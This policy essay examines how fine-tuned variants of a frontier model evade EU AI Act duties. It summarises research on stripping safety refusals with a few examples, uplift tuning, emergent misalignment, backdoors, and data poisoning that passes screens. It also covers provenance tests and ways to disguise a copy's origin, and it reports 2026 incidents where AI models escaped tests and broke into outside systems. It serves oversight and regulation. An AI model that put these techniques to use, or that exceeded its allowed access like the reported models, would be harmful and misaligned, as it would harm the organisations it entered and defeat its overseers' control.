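In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10 to 100 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 different harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received a 5, the worst score.

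| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and on Llama it took five updates to the weights. Moderation tools recognised nothing harmful in another set of ten examples, yet training on it raised the rate to 87 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 per cent for Llama.

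Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. After one pass of training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Mixing in examples of proper refusals reduced the GPT-3.5 figure only to about 20 per cent. A hospital that adapts a model to its own vocabulary could therefore weaken the safeguards without knowing it, and it would not have to report the change under a rule that covers only deliberate removal.

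Both models are obsolete, but later work supports the same conclusion. In 2025 OpenAI researchers cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero in the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, without lowering its score on a hard science test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed safeguards built to survive tampering and concluded that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo them. In October 2026 *Follow the Gradient* confirmed that training examples that weaken safety often look benign. It therefore searches for them by the change each would make to the weights, and it names failed tool use and direct answers as possible sources of the weakened safety.

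### Raised ability

The most informative uplift experiment is reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). To help decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI researchers trained copies of it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

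The altered copy scored much higher on biology than the released model. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The copy still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had produced training data for that task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, and some of it to greater ability.

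Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking ability. Training a copy on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

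The altered copies scored lower than o3, another OpenAI model, on almost all of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same as o3 on outside biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered copies did not reach "High" either.

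This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. Gpt-oss had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, which probably left less to gain from further training. A parent model with less post-training might improve much more.

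O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford studied parent models that had never learned the dangerous subject. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of them, they removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. They then attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject.

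The filtered models largely resisted this attack, which ran for about 10,000 steps. The best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand less than a tenth as much further training. Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model's biology scores were no lower than its general ability would suggest.

O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models without chat training, measured knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, and accept that a better attack might succeed. Their filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a user can supply missing knowledge without any training, although the researchers point out that someone who can search for the documents could also just read them. No defence withstood further training combined with such passages.

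They suspect that good data will be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. The dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000. If that is typical, compute is a poor measure of the effort behind an uplift-tuned copy, because most of the money is spent on data before training starts.

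### Hidden and unexpected changes

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When prompted on subjects unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

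A follow-up, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in all nine models tested, which came from three families and ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With better-chosen data, small models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent in earlier work. One dataset contained about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous advice on extreme sports, according to *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), which reused it.

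How much fine-tuning increases misalignment depends heavily on the data and the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to only 2–5 per cent, and for some runs the margin of error included zero.

Unlike a copy stripped of its refusals, an emergently misaligned copy can still refuse direct harmful requests, according to the research review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). A register that relied only on tests for lost refusals could therefore miss such a copy.

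Deliberate backdoors take little data too. In 2023 Qi and colleagues used 200 examples to add one to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the resulting model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests, close to the original's 1.8 per cent. With it, the rate was 63.3 per cent. The "Sleeper Agents" study of January 2024 showed that such behaviour can be hard to remove. Researchers trained models to be secretly malicious and, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, some of the deception survived their best efforts at safety training.

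Two papers from late 2026 make it harder to rely on inspecting training data. In one of them, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing an automated screen. The Claude model succeeded after enough practice against the screen.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that data that is harmless alone can be harmful in combination with other data. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time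 and still never did so for anyone else.

The same pattern appeared with a harmful trait. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3 per cent of test questions. After training on 970 examples of cheating at small tasks, all with an unusual instruction attached, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent when that instruction was present. When only a fifth of the 970 examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed close to the original rate, at 4.5 per cent.

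Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the same kind of task, so training could link the odd behaviour to either one, and it tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger. The share of the behaviour that shows up in later conversations containing the trigger is

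L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to about 0.76.

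The models were small and the datasets artificial, so the figures may not carry over to a model like P. But the result matters for any agreement that has inspectors approve training data in advance, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. Inspectors who reviewed or tested a dataset one batch at a time could approve every batch even if the full dataset was harmful.

### The amounts beside one third

Three of the experiments can be compared, at least roughly, with the EU's one-third criterion by taking the ratio of new training tokens to those used to train the parent model.

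| Experiment | Further training, in tokens | Parent's training, in tokens | Share of parent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues: 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat | About 250,000 | 2 trillion | One eight-millionth |
| Clarke and colleagues: 970 mixed examples, Qwen3-8B | About 5 million | 36 trillion | One seven-millionth |
| O'Brien and colleagues: attack on a filtered model | 305 million | 550 billion | One 1,800th |

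The first two rows assume 500 tokens per example, and the second also assumes ten passes through the data. One third is more than two million times larger than either result, so the comparison would hold even if those guesses were wrong by a factor of ten. Even the attack that O'Brien's filtered models largely resisted would have had to be 600 times larger to reach one third.

OpenAI's experiment is harder to compare with the one-third threshold because Wallace and colleagues do not say how much compute they used. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its rated speed, a million dollars buys about 9×10²³ FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of Model P's compute. Gpt-oss-120b took much less compute to train than P, so the same amount would be a far larger share of its total, and a few million dollars' worth might well exceed one third. A rule based on shares could therefore cover serious uplift tuning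 of a modest parent but not equally expensive tuning of a very large one, where the result would probably be more dangerous.

A share of the parent model's training may be the wrong unit for backdoors. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Souly and others in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on. If the number needed stays roughly constant, it becomes a smaller share of the training as parent models get larger.

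Nobody knows whether a model's resistance to uplift tuning grows with the amount of training it has had or is a fixed number of tokens. Suppose P's developer had filtered its training data as O'Brien and colleagues did. If resistance grows in proportion to the parent's training, P would withstand about 55 billion tokens, and the 10 billion used to tune the uplift copy would probably not be enough. If resistance is fixed at around 300 million tokens, the copy received more than thirty times as much tuning as the experiment tested. Repeating the experiment on models of several sizes would help settle this.

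A compute threshold low enough to catch dangerous changes that need little compute would also catch training that makes models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that post-training methods devised by automated researchers significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks, while largely preserving general ability.

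### Revealed ability and added ability

People who accept these measurements still disagree about how a register should treat fine-tuned models. Defenders of inheritance say that a little training only reveals what the parent could already do, so the parent's declaration covers the new version. Critics reply that a ready-to-use dangerous copy is a new hazard, regardless of where its knowledge came from.

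The evidence strongly supports the defenders' view that the knowledge in a stripped copy comes from the original model. Five updates to Llama's weights could not have taught it much, yet it then complied with many harmful requests that were not among its training examples. O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training two kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia text with no special connection to biological threats. Models that had learned about the threats before their developers suppressed that knowledge quickly recovered it, while models that had never learned it did not improve. The text could hardly have taught the subject, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the models.

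The uplift-tuned copy combines ability the released model already had with ability that training added. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that had only lost its refusals alongside the version trained further in biology, and a declaration should include the same comparison. Any improvement from removing refusals reveals existing ability. The further improvement in the biology-trained version is closer to added ability, although some of it may come from knowledge that the model already had but used badly.

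The critics' argument depends on how hard it would be for somebody else to make the same copy. Stripping a model takes so little work that a capable thief would gain almost nothing by stealing a stripped copy instead of the parent. A stripped copy does help people who lack the skill or equipment to strip a model themselves, and there seem to be many of them, since *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that some abliterated models on Hugging Face have been downloaded millions of times. An uplift-tuned copy can be well worth stealing even for a capable thief. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods and internal datasets, and they note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A group that stole the finished copy would benefit from all of that work without having to do it.

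The distinction between revealed and added ability is less useful for misaligned and backdoored copies, because fine-tuning mainly changes how the model tends to behave. Some research suggests that emergent misalignment draws on something in the parent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how badly it would score on particular questions afterwards. A defender of inheritance could say that the bad behaviour was latent in P from the start.

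Even if that is true, it may be of little use to an inspector. P's developer cannot try every narrow dataset a customer might use, so P's file would not show which ones bring the behaviour out. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning would not be in P at all.

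## Whether an inspector can establish what a variant came from

Inheritance works only if an inspector who finds an unlabelled copy of Model P can show that it came from P. The copy's maker may deny it, and public records help little. Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but they don't have to, and nobody checks. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models there have no documented parent.

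### What a hash can identify

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with that hash. P's developer could therefore put a hash of P's weights in the declaration without revealing the weights, and an inspector who later found a file with the same hash would know it was an exact copy.

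But changing even one of P's 400 billion weights produces a completely different hash. The safeguard-stripped copy's hash is therefore no more similar to P's than an unrelated model's is. Saving P's weights in a less precise number format also changes the hash. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) rules out hashes as a test of descent for this reason. Hashes can still confirm that the weights running in a data centre are the ones that testers examined.

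### Comparing the weights

Comparing two sets of weights directly gives the strongest evidence of descent. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculations, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. A developer could shuffle them and rearrange their connections to match without changing the model's answers. Models trained separately by two laboratories end up with unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order.

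Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. For each layer, they pair the units of one model with the units they most resemble in the other. The pairing is random if the models are independent, but if they are related, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. The researchers then calculate how likely such an orderly pairing would be by chance and combine the results from all the layers.

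The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, with probabilities too small for ordinary software to store. Because the result is a probability, an inspector can choose the false alarm rate in advance.

Heavy further training does not seem to hide descent. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, equal to 37.5 per cent of the parent's own training. Its origin was still obvious, even though the EU's one-third criterion would make it a new model if an outside company had done the training. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, correctly sorted 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including copies with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. P's extended copy had 40 trillion, which is a similar share of its parent's training to the 37.5 per cent case but about seven times the largest amount Zeng and colleagues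 tested. The copy would probably be traceable, but nobody has checked at that scale.

Thakur and Khoury use a score that is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They tested it on small language models of about 30 million parameters. In the table, "pruning" means removing weights to make a model smaller.

| How the second model was made | Average score against the first |
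|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 6 bits per weight | 0.999 |
| Brief further training | 0.980 |
| Pruning of 30 to 70 per cent of the weights | 0.937 |
| Independent training | 0.003 |
| Distillation from the first model's outputs | 0.002 |

Among larger public models, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against its parent. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, while none of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004.

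Merged models have several parents. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are samples from the same positions in three parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

Bin Adil and Aamir solve this for the shares α. For one merge, they recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where its author had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the inspector must already have the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir supplied a model's more distant ancestors without its actual parent, the calculation spread the shares among those ancestors.

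Their tool also correctly identified the parent of all 13 models in its main test and gave no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs. It failed on SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. *FNF* (2026) describes a method for such cases. It compares how groups of neurons respond to the same inputs and reportedly still works when the models differ in size and depth.

### Deliberate disguise

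Somebody who wants to hide a copy's origin can shuffle its hidden units after training. This defeats Zhu and colleagues' basic test. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, it removed about 95 per cent of the signal from a simple comparison of weights. It did not change their own score, because they calculate it from products of weight matrices in which the order of the units cancels out.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases. In many current models, each hidden unit performs two linked calculations, so anyone who reorders the units must move both together. The test matches the units of two models using one calculation, then checks whether the other gives the same matching. It still detected that models were related after the researchers had replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to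 make Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the first test, however, it does not give an exact probability.

A determined party could go further and train the model to remove evidence of its origin. When Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small model, lowering the score to the threshold for unrelated models reduced the model's performance by 1.5 per cent, and pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 per cent. A government hiding a prohibited model might well accept that loss.

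The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury also don't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a test that can separate closer from more distant relatives, but an inspector would probably do better relying on dates. If P's declaration included a hash, the register would show that P existed before the copy turned up.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

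In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which help determine how much each earlier token influences the next. It then compares how this variation changes from layer to layer in two models.

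Bin Adil and Aamir report that the correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from its online repository, and no neutral party was able to rerun it. Zeng and colleagues caution that such summary statistics may produce false positives.

Two governments would have the same argument with more at stake. An agreement should therefore fix the method, the threshold and a reference set of unrelated models before anyone makes an accusation, so that neither side can choose whichever method clears its own laboratory.

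### Comparing internal activity

An inspector can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity. *REEF* (2024) does this with 200 questions. For each model, the method produces a table of how similar its internal responses are to every pair of questions, and then measures how well the two tables agree:

similarity = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

In centred kernel alignment, K and L are the two tables after centring, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are their overall sizes. Corresponding layers of Llama 2 and its derivatives averaged 0.993 on this measure.

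Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that the measure can be badly misleading. Two sets of random responses, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, scored 0.976. Random responses that long are almost equally unlike one another, so the two tables look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. A standard correction reduced the score to 0.001.

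Even after the correction, seven unrelated language models had similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, perhaps because models trained on similar text learn similar representations. One Qwen3 model resembled an unrelated Qwen2.5 model more closely than it resembled its own fine-tuned version. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran the REEF method, it ranked the correct parent first in only 15 of 22 cases, but in the top three in 21. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how a model's responses change from layer to layer, and report that this method still works after fine-tuning, pruning and merging. Until others have tested it, an inspector with access to the weights should compare the weights first.

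### Fingerprints placed in advance

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to give particular replies to secret queries. Anyone who knows these queries and replies can later use them to test a suspected copy without seeing its weights. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an older scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, that uses eight random strings as queries and counts a model as a copy if it gives the secret reply to at least one.

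Published results conflict on how well these fingerprints survive fine-tuning and merging. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning completely erased one older scheme and made a version of Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable, and that merging quickly erased both. *DNF* (2026) reports that Instructional Fingerprinting had a 100 per cent success rate after fine-tuning and survived merging fairly well. Test conditions may explain the differences. *KinGuard* also reports that its own fingerprint, a body of knowledge taught to the model, had a success rate near 100 per cent under every merging method tested.

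*CTCC* (2025) tested pruning by removing 10 and 20 per cent of models' weights. It found that ProFLingo, which searches for queries that reveal a model's origin instead of planting them, worked less well after pruning than after merging or fine-tuning.

Planted fingerprints would help P's developer identify a stolen copy. They would be much less useful to an inspector who suspected the developer, because the developer knows the fingerprint and can train the model to remove it. The inspector could insist on planting a separate, secret fingerprint, but few laboratories would let a rival government train hidden behaviour into their best model.

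### Judging by the answers alone

Some tests need only a model's answers, which makes them easier to negotiate than tests that need its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give random prompts to a suspected derivative, its possible parent and several unrelated models, and count how often the suspected derivative produces the same next token as each of the others. If it matches the possible parent significantly more often than any unrelated model, they conclude that it is a derivative. In tests on more than 600 models, 5 to 10 per cent of the relationships they reported were wrong, and they missed 10 to 20 per cent of the real ones.

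A newer method tests whether a model has inherited its parent's mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the parent gets wrong. The parent must prefer the same wrong answer by a clear margin whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. The suspected variant is then given the 40 questions, with the options in four different orders, to measure how often it repeats the parent's mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned copy matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

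In a test on 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. Four earlier methods identified between 7 and 19 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, partly because the test often used different prompt formats for the two models in a pair. When both models had the same format, the best of the four identified 81.6 per cent.

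Inspectors could use a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to choose which models to inspect further, but that rate is too high to justify accusing a government. If they screened the roughly 2,500 models that appear on Hugging Face each day, they would wrongly link about 25 of them to P. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against somebody trying to evade them, and a laboratory that knew where the questions came from could train its copy to answer them differently.

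### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the behaviour of another, the teacher, without copying its weights. The student usually starts from its own random weights, so comparing the two models' weights will not show that they are related. Better statistics could not fix this, because the student has inherited no weights. If the student instead starts from a third company's model, an inspector who compares weights will identify that model as the parent and miss the teacher.

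The EU guidance generally treats a provider's own distilled models as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a regulator would have to rely on the provider's records to confirm that a model was distilled from the original. The rule for other developers covers modifications to a model, and training a separate model by distillation probably doesn't count as a modification. A model distilled by another developer would therefore probably need to qualify as a general-purpose model by itself. The European Commission normally expects such a model to be trained with enough compute and to generate language, or to make images or video from text.

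In September 2026 the United States accused Chinese firms of distilling American models. Comparing weights could not settle such an accusation, even if both sides handed theirs over. The American companies' own logs would be better evidence if they recorded who had requested large numbers of answers and what those users had asked.

Tests that compare models' answers may help a little. Zhang and colleagues count distilled students as relatives of their teachers, but models can also give similar answers because they were trained on similar data. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distillation raised the student's agreement with its teacher on the most likely next token by only 1.4 percentage points. An agreement would do better to treat every distilled student as a new system and require its developer to name the teacher.

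### What the alteration did

Proof that a copy came from P doesn't show what the copy's maker changed. *RESF* (2025) describes a test that detects whether a company has altered the model behind an online service, with up to 98.8 per cent accuracy even after minimal fine-tuning. An inspector could learn from the test that the service was no longer running the declared weights, but not whether the company had improved the model's French or removed its safeguards.

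An inspector can usually detect missing safeguards by comparing how often P and the copy refuse harmful requests. But a laboratory could train a copy without safeguards to refuse these requests unless the prompt contains a password. Qi and colleagues' backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved much like this. A laboratory could use the same method to hide an uplift-tuned copy's extra skill.

Backdoors are hard to find because the inspector doesn't know the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token triggers, which is far too many to try. Examining the model's internal activity is more promising. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their "Sleeper Agents" models, and these detected with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. Such classifiers could protect a model in use, but an inspector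 examining it beforehand would still need an input that set off the bad behaviour.

Testing a model's answers also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody can add a backdoor that no efficient test of the answers can find. An input triggers the backdoor if it carries a valid digital signature, which the altered model can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

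That proof assumes that the inspector can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, even someone with the full weights can't detect the backdoor. Passing every test therefore cannot prove that a copy has no backdoor, although this result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model produces undetectable ones.

Inspectors could establish more with a complete record of the training. For the smallest copies, they could repeat the training from P's declared weights, which would take about 50 minutes on sixteen chips for the stripped copy. If the result matched, they would know that the record was accurate and that nobody had added an undeclared step. They would need the same data, code and random choices, and small differences in how chips round numbers could still prevent an exact match. They would also have to judge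 whether the data was harmful, which Clarke and colleagues' experiments suggest is difficult.

### What each rule needs from inspectors

A rule based on inheritance needs proof of descent. Inspectors can largely establish descent when they can compare both sets of weights and nobody has tried hard to disguise the copy. Getting access to P's weights may be harder than comparing them. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints take up about 1.5 megabytes each, so P's developer could put one on the register instead of the weights. Inspectors would first need to confirm that the fingerprint came from P, and somebody should check how much a rival could learn from it.

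To apply a compute threshold, inspectors must know how much training separates the copy from its parent. Similarity scores tend to fall with further training, as CodeLlama's did, but the methods described here don't convert a score into FLOP. Inspectors would have to rely on training records or chip monitoring.

A behavioural rule requires tests of the copy and comparable results for its parent. Inspectors can get both for openly missing safeguards and for abilities that testers can draw out, but not for behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger.

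If parties must declare every sizeable training run, inspectors mainly need to monitor chips. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But their draft sets a lower limit for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, so inspectors would still need to know which kind of training took place. A laboratory could claim to be training a new model while continuing to train P. Inspectors could expose this by asking for an early checkpoint and comparing its weights with P's.

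## Variants that never leave the laboratory

An inspector can compare a suspicious copy with Model P only if a rule requires the copy's holder to disclose that it exists. EU law is poorly suited to this because its duties for general-purpose models mostly start when a company places a model on the EU market, meaning it first supplies the model there in the course of business. Laboratories seldom supply hazardous research copies to anyone. They make a copy for an experiment, keep it on their own machines and may delete it afterwards.

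### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act excludes research in three places. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion has no end date, so a university could keep a backdoored model for years without coming under the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity, but only until the system or model goes on the market or into service, and it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63), as quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

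If P's developer made the backdoored copy, studied it for a month and deleted it, the copy would fit all three exclusions when judged alone. The uplift-tuned copy fits two of them but is less certain to fit Article 2(6), because a developer that trains it to decide whether P is safe to sell has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one.

The duties to document a model, test it, secure it and report serious incidents all presuppose that it is on the market, which leaves a gap for variants that stay in the laboratory. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), attributes this gap to early legislation written for finished, static models.

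Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission gives nine examples of how a model reaches the market, and in eight of them people outside the company gain access to it, for instance by download or through an app. In the ninth, a company uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

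If P's developer used a stripped copy to write most of the training data for its next public chatbot, that copy would arguably be essential to a product, but a backdoored copy that exists for one experiment would not be. The uplift-tuned copy is harder to classify. The developer may need it to test P properly before release, but the example seems to refer to models that help deliver a service, and the Commission wants each case assessed separately anyway.

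Recital 97 in the Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to any product and do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Andrš adds that the question is especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since companies often run such systems internally.

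### Whether P brings its copies with it

A better argument for covering the copies is that they count as the parent model, P. Under the lifecycle reading and the Code of Practice's definition of a model, a copy that P's developer makes is still P, which is already on the market. The exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) end at market launch, so they no longer apply to the copy. The developer doesn't need a separate file for every copy, but it can't also claim that each one is a separate, unreleased model.

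Because Article 2(6) has no end date, the developer could still rely on it by arguing that it made this copy purely for science. That argument seems to fail if the copy is not a separate model, because the exclusion would then have to cover P, which nobody developed solely for research. However, the Court of Justice is not bound by the guidelines and could apply the exclusion to each copy separately.

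The argument does not cover copies that outsiders make. If an institute downloads P's weights and plants a backdoor in them to study it, the lifecycle reading does not apply, the institute is far below the one-third criterion, and it places nothing on the market.

It also fails for a model from a new pre-training run until the developer releases some version of it, because until then there is no marketed parent. The most capable model in a laboratory will often be of this kind. The Commission may at least know that such a model is coming, because developers must give notice of runs that will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but the notice would contain nothing about research copies. It is also unclear how this requirement fits with a definition that excludes models still in development.

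### The dispute of autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

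OpenAI's case resembles that of the hazardous copies of P. Huxiu notes that the models misbehaved while safeguards were reduced, and Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Whether the Act covered that model through a parent would depend on whether it shared a pre-training run with anything OpenAI had released.

By the end of August, the AI Office had sent information requests to more than thirty providers, by Huxiu's count. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. The AI Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, according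 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

Lawyers doubted that the Commission had the power. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that an agent does not enter service by escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

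Under the official's reading, a laboratory would have no enforceable duty to contain a test model until containment had failed, so one of two equally careless laboratories could break the law while the other, by luck, did not. This reading also conflicts with *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), which includes the evaluation of models before release among the Commission's new powers. That power would make little sense if the Act never applied before release. Incident reporting has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face breach but may not require one for future incidents.

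On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had announced no finding against either.

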